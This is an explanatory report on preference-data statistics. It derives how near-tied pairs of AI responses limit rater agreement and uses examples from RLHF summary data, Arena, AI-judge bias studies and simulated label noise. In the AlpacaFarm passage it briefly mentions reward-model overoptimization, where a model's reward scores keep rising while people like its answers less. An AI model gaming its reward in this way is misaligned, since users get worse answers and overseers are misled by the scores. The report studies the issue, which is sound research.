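# How near-tied pairs limit agreement between preference raters

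## What does it mean for two raters to agree about a preference?

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a request (the prompt) and two AI responses to it, then picks the better response. Companies that build language models, the AI systems that write text, collect these judgements in very large numbers. Two raters who judge the same pair often choose differently, so the companies also measure how often the choices match. Developers commonly treat this measure, the agreement rate, as a check on their raters, but it also depends on the material, particularly on how much better one response is than the other.

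A *rater* is whoever makes the judgement, usually a person, though developers sometimes use an AI model instead. A *pair* here always means two responses to one prompt, shown together for comparison, not two people.

### Why developers collect comparisons

Much of what people ask of a language model has no correct answer to check against. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on training language models, illustrates this with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two leading chatbots wrote for the same prompt in February 2025. One is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and plays on a goldfish's supposed three-second memory. No program can check which is better, but a reader can say which one she prefers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,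 a core reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, turned such choices into training material. The team, at OpenAI, took posts from the forum site Reddit and gathered short summaries of them, some by the post's own author and others by language models. They paid people to choose the better of two summaries, and released more than 64,000 of these comparisons. On the comparisons they trained a *reward model*, a second model that gives any summary a numerical score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

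chance that a rater prefers summary 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give one half, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The team then trained the summarising model by trial and error to write summaries that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some form of it has been used to make chatbots ever since.

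People also use comparisons to rank finished models. On Arena, a public website, visitors read two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the votes to compute a Bradley–Terry rating, which is the formula above with one score for each model instead of one for each response. A model's place on the leaderboard then depends on how often visitors preferred its answers.

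### Counting agreement

Measuring agreement requires at least two raters to judge the same pair. A second judgment costs as much as the first, so developers usually pay for it on only part of the data. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single rater and drew about 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. When two raters judge the same pairs, their agreement rate is the share of pairs on which both picked the same response. Two raters guessing at random would agree half the time. The hired raters agreed 73% of the time, give or take 2 points, in the team's main evaluations and 72% of the time in the training data.

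Even this simple count involves choices. The raters used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better. When the researchers compared a rater's answers with their own, they ignored the confidence, kept only the direction of each preference, and excluded any comparison on which either side had expressed indifference.

With more than two raters, "agreement" could mean that everyone made the same choice or that a majority did. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, describes the most common approach, which is to check whether each possible pair of raters made the same choice and then average the results.

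*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs of summaries from the Reddit data that received 22 votes each. One pair summarizes a post about a road trip across the United States. In the shorter summary, the writer asks whether to revisit childhood memories or go to places they have never seen. In the longer one, the writer asks for the best route and then asks much the same question. The raters split evenly, with eleven choosing each summary.

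The other post is by someone who is dating a married man. The first summary says the man still lives with his wife, includes a confusing sentence about what friends see, and ends with a plea for help. The second explains that he is separated but still lives with her, and that none of the writer's friends support the writer. All 22 raters chose the second summary.

Twenty-two people make 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 combinations of two. On the road-trip pair, the eleven who liked the shorter summary form 55 matching combinations and the eleven who liked the longer one form another 55, so 110 of the 231 match, or 47.6%. The figure is slightly below one half because nobody is compared with herself. On the married-man pair, all 231 combinations match.

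Agreement averages 74% across the two pairs. That is almost exactly the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured across their evaluations, but it describes neither pair well.

In this report, "agreement rate" means *raw agreement*, written A. Chance-corrected statistics such as kappa, unlike A, adjust for the matches that guessing alone would produce.

### The preference probability of a pair

The *preference probability* of a pair, p, is the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks the first response. Nobody observes p directly, but we can estimate it from the votes. The estimate is 11/22, or one half, for the road-trip pair, and zero for the married-man pair if we take the baffling summary as the first response.

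Which response counts as "first" is arbitrary, and swapping the two turns p into 1 − p. The *margin*, d = |p − 1/2|, is the same in either order. It runs from 0, where raters split evenly, to 1/2, where they all choose the same response. A *near tie* is a pair whose p is close to one half. Where a number is needed, "close" means between 0.4 and 0.6. This corresponds to a margin of at most 0.1, or a gap of at most about 0.4 between the scores of a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly. The exact range is a choice, and a stricter one, such as 0.45 to 0.55, would give fewer near ties in the same data.

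The votes only estimate p, and the estimate is rough even with 22 raters. A pair with p at exactly one half splits 11–11 about one time in six, and a pair with p at 0.4 does so about one time in nine, so the road-trip votes are too few to distinguish those two values. A unanimous vote doesn't prove a full margin either. If one rater in ten really preferred the baffling summary, 22 votes would still come out 22–0 about a tenth of the time. Most pairs in the Reddit data got only one vote, which reveals almost nothing about p. That is a good reason to pool many pairs into one agreement rate, but it also makes the pooled rate hard to interpret.

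Agreement is simplest to define under *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one of two responses however slight her preference. A rater who finds two summaries equally good must still choose one, and the data don't distinguish her choice from one that reflects a real preference. Some interfaces use a scale or allow ties instead. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which has no midpoint and so still forces a direction, and a five-point scale with a tie at its centre. Arena has also offered a tie button.

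### Two readings of p

Raters can split evenly over two responses because they find them equally good or because they value different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor lean towards the first explanation. They argue that agreement depends heavily on a pair's "quality differential", and give the example of two copies of the Mona Lisa, where people will agree if one copy is plainly worse. That is surely right, but it doesn't follow that two responses are equally good whenever raters split evenly. Stiennon and colleagues show a hard comparison, picked from ten on which their raters had disagreed, in which the choice is between accuracy and coverage. Readers who care most about accuracy and readers who care most about coverage could split evenly over such a pair even if none of them were indifferent.

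Here p can mean the chance that one wavering person picks the first response on a given day, or the share of a population that prefers it. Louis Thurstone described both versions in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927, for judgements about things like the heaviness of weights and the quality of handwriting. In his Case I, one observer judges the same two specimens repeatedly and does not always give the same answer. In his Case II, each member of a group of observers judges them once.

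Firm disagreement and indifference can produce the same rate of agreement. Suppose 100 raters judge the road-trip pair. Either 50 firmly prefer the shorter summary and 50 the longer, or all 100 can barely tell the summaries apart and each chooses as if by tossing a coin. In both cases the vote splits at or near 50–50, and two raters drawn at random match about half the time. Real groups are presumably a mixture, with some people firm and others wavering to different degrees. Then p is the average of their individual probabilities, and if two raters are drawn at random from a large group and judge independently, their chance of matching depends only on that average.

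An even split between raters can mean two things. If the raters have firm preferences, there are two kinds of reader, and a model that learns to write the shorter sort of summary will disappoint half of them every time. If the raters are choosing at random, either summary will do. Thurstone saw that going from one person to a group required an assumption. He thought it safe for practical purposes, at least "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen. The assumption is much more doubtful for AI responses, where one person wants detail and another wants brevity.

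People sometimes change their preferences when they judge the same pair again. In the experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated that answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". The group was small, and some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than reversals. Still, raters who depart from their own answers about a third of the time won't always agree with someone else's.

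A rater who wavers can still give useful answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider a rater who chooses response A over response B in 75% of contexts. They accept that this is often best understood as a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defend training on it. But they worry that the same instability can come from people who have no preference and answer only because the task demands it, or from people who respond to the wording or the order of presentation. They also describe how raters who each answer consistently can still disagree with one another. When asked for the more "helpful" response, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on.

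### What could produce 73%

Careless raters could produce the 73% figure. If every pair had an obvious winner and each rater independently chose wrongly on 16% of pairs, two raters would agree on about 73% of them. A single unusual rater can also bring average agreement down to this level. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians label 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal, with average agreement of 73%. One obstetrician calls 12 traces abnormal, while the others each call between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without that obstetrician, agreement among the other four is 88%.

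Differences in taste could produce the same level of agreement as labelling mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates such mistakes from cases where several answers are valid for different users, as when one person likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. If 16% of people preferred the less popular response in every pair, and nobody made a mistake, two raters would again agree about 73% of the time.

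The raters could also be careful and like-minded but have judged many pairs with little to choose between them. Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the noise in their data to "comparisons being quite difficult and subjective", which could mean close pairs, differing tastes, or both. The distinction mattered for the raters, because the team screened new raters partly on agreement with the researchers and dismissed the lowest performers. Replacing raters makes sense if they are careless, but it doesn't help with a pair like the road trip, on which 22 new raters might well split evenly again.

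## How does a near-tied pair limit agreement?

If the preference probability p of the road-trip pair is exactly one half, any two raters will pick the same summary only half the time, however careful they are. The short calculation behind this also applies to lopsided pairs.

### From p to an agreement rate

Draw two raters at random from a large pool and have them judge the same pair separately, under forced choice. They can match in two ways. Each picks the first response with probability p, so both pick it with probability p × p, or p². Each picks the second with probability 1 − p, so both pick that one with probability (1 − p)². These outcomes exclude each other, so their chances add:

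chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²

The margin d makes the formula easier to read. Call the more popular response "first", so that p = 1/2 + d. Then p² is 1/4 + d + d², and (1 − p)² is 1/4 − d + d². The two middle terms cancel, which leaves:

chance that two raters agree = 1/2 + 2d²

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) derives the same result in terms of disagreement. Two independently drawn raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, where μ = 2p − 1 is the lead of one response over the other.

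| p | Margin d | Both pick the first | Both pick the second | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 36% | 16% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |

A 60–40 split lifts agreement only two points above a coin flip, because the gain is 2d² and the margin d is only 0.1. Doubling d to 0.2 quadruples the gain to eight points. When raters are nearly unanimous, a little dissent lowers agreement sharply. If p falls from 1 to 0.95, agreement drops by 9.5 points, since each dissenter disagrees with almost everyone else. To reach 90% agreement, 2d² has to equal 0.4, which puts d at about 0.447 and p at about 0.95, so only about one rater in nineteen can dissent.

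The number of votes needed to detect a preference also depends on the square of d, the majority's share minus one half. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, puts it at about 2.63/d² for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test. A 60–40 preference needs about 263 votes, and a 56–44 preference about 731. Lee compares whole models, but the same calculation applies to independent votes on a single pair.

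### Averaging over a dataset

A dataset contains pairs with many different margins. If each pair counts equally, the expected agreement rate is the average of 1/2 + 2d² over all of them:

A = 1/2 + 2 × (mean of d²)

The two Reddit pairs have estimated margins of 0 and 1/2, so the mean of d² is 0.125 and A is 75%. This is slightly above the 74% agreement counted among only 22 raters.

Agreement depends on the average squared margin, so the spread of margins matters as well as their average. If every pair in a dataset splits 75–25, the average margin is 0.25 and agreement is 62.5%. If half the pairs are coin flips and the other half are unanimous, the average margin is still 0.25, but agreement is 75%.

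A close contest between two models is weak evidence of how close their individual responses are. Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena had a margin of 0.10 or less. Two such models might write nearly identical answers, or one might be clearly better on half the prompts and the other on the rest. In the second case, each model wins half the votes even though raters agree on nearly every pair of responses.

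Exact ties put a ceiling on the whole dataset. Let a share f of the pairs be coin flips. Each of them contributes one half to the average, and every other pair contributes at most 1, so:

A ≤ f × 1/2 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 − f/2

If 30% of pairs are exact ties (f = 0.3), they contribute 15 percentage points of agreement and the remaining pairs contribute at most 70, so A cannot exceed 85%. A reaches that ceiling only if raters are unanimous on every remaining pair. If they split 90–10 on those pairs instead, which is still a strong preference, A falls to about 72%. Raters agree at most 52% of the time on a near-tied pair with p between 0.4 and 0.6, so replacing the exact ties with such pairs raises the ceiling only to 85.6%.

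This limit applies to the expected agreement rate, so a small sample can exceed it by luck. If two raters judge 100 pairs and 30 of those are coin flips, they will match on 18 or more of the 30 nearly one time in five, and could then agree on 88% of all pairs. Judging more carefully won't raise the expected rate, because neither response in an exact tie is better. If the developer tells all raters to choose the shorter response when in doubt, p on those pairs moves towards 0 or 1 and agreement rises, but the raters don't become better judges of quality.

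### From a quality gap to p

Under the standard statistical models, p should be near one half when two responses are close in quality. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes these models as a single equation. Each object has a "worth", and the chance that a judge prefers one object to another is F(difference in worth), where F is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. The equation is the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use, if F is the logistic curve, and Thurstone's model if F is the cumulative normal curve.

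A judge's impression of a specimen fluctuates, and Thurstone called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". When comparing two specimens, the judge picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the typical impressions of the two are close together relative to their spread, the judge will often pick the worse one.

In Case V, the simplest version of the model, the noise in judging a response, called its dispersion, is the same for every response. The gap in quality between two responses is then 1.414 × x dispersions, where x is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to p, the proportion of judgments that favor the better response. The factor 1.414 is the square root of two, which enters because both impressions fluctuate. A p of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 dispersions, and a p of 0.95 to about 2.3. Raters therefore come close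 to a coin flip when the gap is less than about a third of a dispersion.

The Bradley–Terry model behaves the same way. When the gap between the two scores is small, the margin is about a quarter of the gap, so agreement is about 1/2 + gap²/8. Halving the gap therefore removes three quarters of the agreement above chance.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that this model assumes every response has one true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic curve. In this version, a given rater always makes the same choice, so the randomness comes only from which rater gets the pair. They point out that the same formula follows if the judgments themselves are random, so a good fit can't show whether individual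 raters are indifferent or raters disagree with each other.

The choice between the logistic and normal curves hardly matters near a tie. Ralph Bradley reports in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that the two give very similar results in practice, citing a 1958 comparison of typewriter carbon papers. They differ slightly on lopsided pairs. If the curves are scaled to match at p = 0.6, a gap that gives p = 0.95 on the logistic curve gives about 0.967 on the normal one, so agreement is 94% instead of 90.5%.

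Cattelan's running example contains a near tie. Researchers asked 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics where they would rather spend a semester abroad, offering six universities two at a time. Between Milan and St. Gallen, 135 chose Milan, 140 chose St. Gallen and 28 had no preference. Thurstone's model, fitted to all the answers, puts St. Gallen ahead by 0.085. The probability p that a student prefers St. Gallen is then about 0.53, and two students would agree 50.2% of the time. London leads Stockholm by 0.98 on the same scale, so p is about 0.84 and two students would agree 73% of the time.

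Noise can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) divides the score gap by a noise level that depends on the prompt. With a gap of 1 and noise of 1, p is 0.73 and agreement is 61%. If the prompt is so vague that the noise triples, p falls to 0.58 and agreement to 51% for the same gap. Votes depend only on the ratio of gap to noise, so responses of clearly different quality can form a near tie if raters can't tell from the prompt what the user wanted.

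### Two particular raters

The formula assumes that both raters come at random from the same large pool. Small projects often have two fixed people judge everything, and those two may lean in different directions. If one picks the first response with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, they agree with probability:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The probability that two raters agree is 1/2 + 2(p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of preferring the first response. Agreement is above one half when both raters lean toward the same response. It is below one half when they lean toward different responses, which is impossible under the random-draw formula. If one rater is equally likely to choose either response, the probability of agreement is exactly one half, no matter how strongly the other rater leans.

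Bradley repeats an example from the 1952 paper that introduced the model. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each taster compared each pair of diets five times. In the ten comparisons involving diet 1, the first taster chose it once and the second chose it seven times. The fitted model put the chance of preferring diet 1 to diet 3 at 0.10 for the first taster and 0.76 for the second. The average is 0.43, a near tie, for which the random-draw formula gives 51% agreement, while the formula for two fixed raters gives 29%. These probabilities are rough because there were so few tastings, but Bradley also attributed the differences in the data to the tasters' opposed preferences.

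Averaging over many randomly drawn pairs of raters gives the original formula again. Because the two raters are drawn independently, the average of p₁p₂ is p × p, and the same reasoning applies to the other term.

That step fails when one rater judges the pair twice, because the two probabilities are the same number, and the average of a square is at least as large as the square of the average. Raters therefore match themselves at least as often as they match each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates depends only on how much the raters' stable leanings vary. On an evenly split pair, raters match themselves every time if they have firm opinions and half the time if they choose at random.

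Which pairs are nearly tied also depends partly on which raters are recruited. In a fuller version of the Vienna model, Cattelan takes the students' languages into account. By the model's estimates, a student with good Italian would choose Milan with probability 78% and St. Gallen with probability 14%, while for a student without good Italian the probabilities are 41% and 47%. Milan and St. Gallen are therefore nearly tied for the second group but far apart for the first.

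### Judgments that are not independent

Multiplying p by p also requires that the two raters answer independently. If raters talk before answering, they will match more often than the formula predicts. In general, agreement is 1/2 + 2d² + 2c, where c is the chance that both pick the first response, minus p².

AI judges may make the same errors because many of them learned from similar text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items that had known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is about as informative as 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the model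 family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

These results don't necessarily contradict the formula, which requires independence only *within* a pair, once p for that pair is fixed. Suppose each judge is right 98% of the time on easy items and 5% of the time on trick questions, and the judges err independently on each item. All nine would then be right on most easy items and wrong on most trick questions. Their errors would be heavily correlated across the dataset, yet p² + (1 − p)² would hold for every item. The studies do undermine the habit of treating agreement as evidence that the judges are right.

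### The order on the screen

The order in which responses are shown can create a dependence between raters' votes on a pair. Suppose two responses are exactly tied and each rater picks the first-shown one with probability s. If everyone sees the same order, two raters agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². That is 58% at s = 0.7, and 100% if everyone always picks the first-shown response. The votes would show a clear preference, but the agreement above 50% would come from the display order rather than a shared view of quality.

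Shuffling the order separately for each rater brings agreement on the tied pair back to 50%, because each response appears first half the time. If the two raters always see opposite orders, agreement at s = 0.7 drops to 42%. Shuffling lowers agreement on clear pairs, though. Suppose 90% of raters would choose the better response on its merits, but in a fifth of cases a rater goes by position instead. With shuffled orders, p falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and agreement from 82% to about 70%.

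People's bias towards one position seems to be weak. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first 36.5%, with the rest tied. They suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response won only 53% of the tasks that had a winner. Even if position explains that whole lead, a bias of that size adds about 0.2 percentage points to agreement on a tied pair. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read the responses, detected no bias towards either position.

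Position affects AI judges more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries in both orders under forced choice. Depending on the judge, the same slot won both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, so swapping the summaries changed the winner. A judge answering at random would also pick the same slot twice half the time, so these rates alone don't prove that the judges favor one slot. Repeating one slot much more often than the other is better evidence. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in only 4.2%.

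Shuffling the order of two responses can't cancel a bias toward a feature of the responses, such as length. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same comparisons. The difference grew to 9.1 percentage points in ratings of overall quality where one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses may often be better, but when two equally good responses differ in length, judges who share this bias will agree more than half the time, whatever order they see them in.

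## What does a reported agreement rate reveal about the number of near ties?

The agreement rate A is 1/2 plus twice the average squared margin. Stiennon and colleagues measured 73% agreement between their hired raters, so the average squared margin is 0.115. The rate determines only this average, and very different collections of pairs can have the same one.

If every pair has the same margin, that margin must be √0.115, or about 0.34, so p is about 0.84 and the data contain no near ties.

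Now suppose 54% of the pairs are exact ties, where each rater picks at random, and raters are unanimous on the other 46%. The ties contribute 27 points of agreement and the unanimous pairs contribute 46, which again makes 73%.

A developer who sees only the 73% agreement rate can't tell the "84–16 dataset" from the "coin-flip dataset", but would want to treat them differently. In the 84–16 dataset, about one label in six goes against the majority view, and buying more votes per pair would correct most of those labels. In the coin-flip dataset, buying more votes would waste money, because one vote is enough to settle the unanimous pairs and no number of votes will settle the rest.

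### How many near ties are possible?

The coin-flip dataset is close to the worst case. Let s be the share of pairs whose margin is at most δ. Each of those pairs has a squared margin of at most δ², and every other pair has one of at most 1/4, so the average squared margin is at most sδ² + (1 − s)/4. Putting that into the formula for A and solving for s gives:

s ≤ 2(1 − A) / (1 − 4δ²)

For near ties as defined here, δ is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.96, so with 73% agreement, at most 0.54/0.96, or 56%, of pairs can be near ties. A dataset reaches that limit if 56% of its pairs split exactly 60–40 and raters are unanimous on all the others. Narrowing the band barely changes the limit, which is 54.5% for pairs with p between 0.45 and 0.55 and 54% for exact ties.

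The lower limit on the share of near ties is usually zero. If the agreement rate A is above 1/2 + 2δ², all the pairs could share one margin larger than δ, as they do in the 84–16 dataset. With δ at 0.1, that threshold is 52%, and almost every agreement rate that developers publish is higher. Below 52%, some pairs must be near ties. They make up at least half the pairs at 51%, and at 50% every pair is an exact tie.

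A high agreement rate tells us more about the number of near ties than a low one does. If raters agree 95% of the time, at most about 10% of pairs can be near ties, however often raters agree on the other pairs. A rate in the seventies, like that of the Reddit raters, rules out very little.

Knowing which model wrote each response can sometimes narrow the range of possible near-tie shares. If a new model's answers won 84% of the votes against an old model's, and raters agreed 73% of the time, then p would have to be about 0.84 on every pair, because any variation around that average would raise agreement above 73%. Less lopsided results don't narrow the range much. In the Reddit evaluations, raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Suppose they also agreed with each other 73% of the time. The chance of a rater preferring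 the model's summary could have been 84% on two thirds of the pairs and 16% on the rest, with no near ties. Or 54% of the pairs could have been exact ties, with all raters preferring the model's summary on another 34% and the human-written one on the remaining 12%.

### What a smooth spread of quality adds

Neither extreme looks much like real data. The two Reddit pairs that Gooding and Mansoor print show that margins differ from pair to pair, and there is no obvious reason for them to take only the values 0 and 1/2. It seems more natural to assume that some pairs are close, some are lopsided and most are in between. Under that assumption, an agreement rate gives a single estimate of the number of near ties.

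The standard version starts from Thurstone's model, in which each rater perceives the true quality gap plus her own independent, normally distributed noise. It also assumes that the true gaps follow a normal distribution centered on zero. The correlation between two raters' perceived gaps, ρ, is then the share of the variance in perceived gaps that comes from the true gaps.

Two raters agree when their perceived gaps are both positive or both negative. The chance that two such quantities are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), a result that usually goes by the name of Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) notes that Stieltjes had it earlier. There is a short geometric proof in *Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Copula Correlations* (2026). Plot one rater's perception against the other's, and stretch the plot until the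 cloud of points is round. Every direction from the center is now equally likely. The points where both perceptions are positive fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ), out of a full circle of 2π. Both being negative is just as likely, so doubling gives:

A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the wedge grows from a quarter of the circle to half of it, and agreement rises from 50% to 100%.

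An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a ρ of 0.66, so the standard deviation of the true gaps is about 1.4 times that of the noise. A pair has p between 0.4 and 0.6 when the size of its true gap is less than 0.253 standard deviations of the noise, because 60% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.253 standard deviations above its center. That distance is 0.18 standard deviations of the gaps. About 14% of a bell curve lies that close to its center, so on this model about one pair in seven is a near tie.

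Another approach is to assume a distribution for p directly, without using quality gaps. The usual choice is a symmetric beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a single parameter, a. As a increases, the values of p shift from near 0 and 1 towards one half. The agreement rate A is then 1/2 + 1/(2(2a + 1)). When a is 1, every value of p is equally common, so A is two thirds and 20% of pairs have p between 0.4 and 0.6.

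| Agreement | Most near ties possible | Near ties, normal gaps | Near ties, beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| 73% | 56% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 42% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 21% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

The two models give almost the same answers, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the models are similar and both assume that nothing special happens near a tie. At two-thirds agreement they are identical, since normally distributed gaps also produce a uniform distribution of p there. At higher or lower agreement rates, their distributions of p change shape in much the same way.

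An agreement rate of 73% can occur with no near ties or with many. Suppose a developer removes pairs that look close before sending the rest to raters, and the share of raters who prefer the more popular response is spread evenly between 65% and 100%. Agreement is then 73%, and there are no near ties. Suppose instead that the pairs come from one model answering the same prompt twice, and the two answers are practically identical in 30% of pairs. If the remaining pairs follow the normal model and overall agreement is 73%, about 36% of all pairs are near ties. Both cases are at least as plausible as a normal distribution across all pairs.

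Sampling error affects the estimate much less than the assumed shape does. Raising the agreement rate from 71% to 75%, one standard error either side of 73%, lowers the normal model's estimate of near ties from 16% to 13%, while changing the assumed shape can take it anywhere from 0 to 56%. If Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons marked as indifferent, as they did when scoring raters against researchers, the 73% figure also excludes some of the closest pairs.

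The same problem occurs with emotion labels. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree about the emotion. The main dataset had only 3.4 raters per text, and the estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103% of the error, depending on the statistical estimator. Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

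### Assuming that every pair is alike

In many simulations, researchers create something like the 84–16 dataset without noting it. To imitate human raters, they take labels from a reliable source and reverse each one with the same probability, so obvious pairs are mislabeled as often as close ones.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reversed 25% of the labels from a large reward model, reasoning that human raters often disagree about 25% of the time. But two raters who each err independently on 25% of pairs agree on only 62.5% of them. For the raters to disagree on 25% of pairs, each should err on about 15%. Coste and colleagues do cite a range of 60 to 75% for human agreement, which includes 62.5%.

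*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework in which language models stand in for paid raters, uses the same 25% figure. It creates 13 simulated raters by varying the underlying model and the prompt, then reverses 25% of the resulting preferences at random to imitate people's inconsistency with themselves. It adds this variability because training on the consistent preferences of a single GPT-4 prompt didn't produce the overoptimization that occurs with human data, where a model's reward scores keep rising while people like its answers less.

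The 13 simulated raters disagree more on some pairs than on others, but the random reversals then halve every margin. If 100% of the simulated raters favored a response before the reversals, 75% do afterwards, and a 70–30 pair becomes a 60–40 pair. No pair can have agreement above 62.5%, and some pairs that were not near ties become near ties. The developers found that a single vote differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 26% for the simulated raters without the reversals and 43% with them. Fewer reversals would therefore have matched people better on this measure.

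Uniform reversal is still in use. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which presents a training method meant to cope with unreliable labels, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs, chosen at random. If the original labels were all clearly correct, two raters who each independently made errors on 30% of pairs would agree 58% of the time, even with no near ties in the data.

Other researchers reject the assumption. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in preference data typically depends on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests this kind of noise on labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The researchers reversed these labels more often when the two preferences were similar in strength, which they call a more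 realistic noise model.

The choice affects what a simulation can test. If a quarter of the labels on obvious pairs are wrong, a training method can find many of them by looking for labels that contradict a large difference in score. The coin-flip dataset has no such labels, because raters disagree only on pairs where neither answer is a mistake. A method that does well on uniformly reversed labels may therefore do nothing for data full of near ties.

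### A third rater adds nothing about the spread

In *TripScore* (2025), Qu, Xiao and colleagues made the same assumption about real raters and tried to check it. They had 203 travel specialists compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three specialists to each pair. Each specialist could choose either itinerary or answer that neither was good enough. Two specialists judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time on average. The team assumed that every specialist gives the true answer with the same probability r on every pair, and otherwise picks one of the other two answers at random. Agreement is then r² + (1 − r)²/2, and setting this equal to 0.7169 gives r = 0.839. They used this figure as the limit of human reliability when they scored their automatic evaluator.

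As a check, the team used r to predict how often all three specialists would agree. The prediction was about 59%, and the observed figure was 59.0%. This match is only weak support for the assumption, because nearly any assumption would have passed the same check.

To see why, take three raters under forced choice. With only two possible answers, either all three match or exactly two do. When all three match, so do all three of the possible pairings of raters. When only two match, one pairing in three does. If U is the share of pairs on which the three are unanimous, then A = U + (1 − U)/3, and therefore:

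U = (3A − 1)/2

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any set of votes with exactly three per pair, whatever the spread of p and even if the raters don't judge independently. At 73% agreement, three raters are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs in the 84–16 dataset, the coin-flip dataset and every dataset in between. A developer who pays for a third vote on every pair gets a more precise value of A but learns nothing new about how many pairs are close.

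The travel specialists could also choose a third answer, so all three could differ. The formula for U must then add half the share of pairs with these three-way splits. With 71.69% agreement and no three-way splits, it gives 57.5% unanimity. The observed 59.0% implies three-way splits on about 3% of pairs, as does the model of Qu and colleagues. Their check therefore confirmed how rare three-way splits were, but it could not have detected a mixture of obvious pairs and coin flips.

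Three votes are also a poor guide to whether any single pair is a near tie. Three raters are unanimous on a true coin flip a quarter of the time, and about 23% of the unanimous pairs in the coin-flip dataset are exact ties. Split votes can mislead too. Both datasets have 2–1 votes on 40.5% of pairs, but those pairs are all ties in the coin-flip dataset and none are near ties in the 84–16 dataset.

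### A fourth rater does help

Four raters split 2–2 with probability 6p²(1 − p)², since there are six ways to choose which two pick the first response. Across pairs, the rate of 2–2 splits depends on the spread of p as well as on A. A 50–50 pair splits 2–2 three times in eight, while an 84–16 pair does so about one time in nine.

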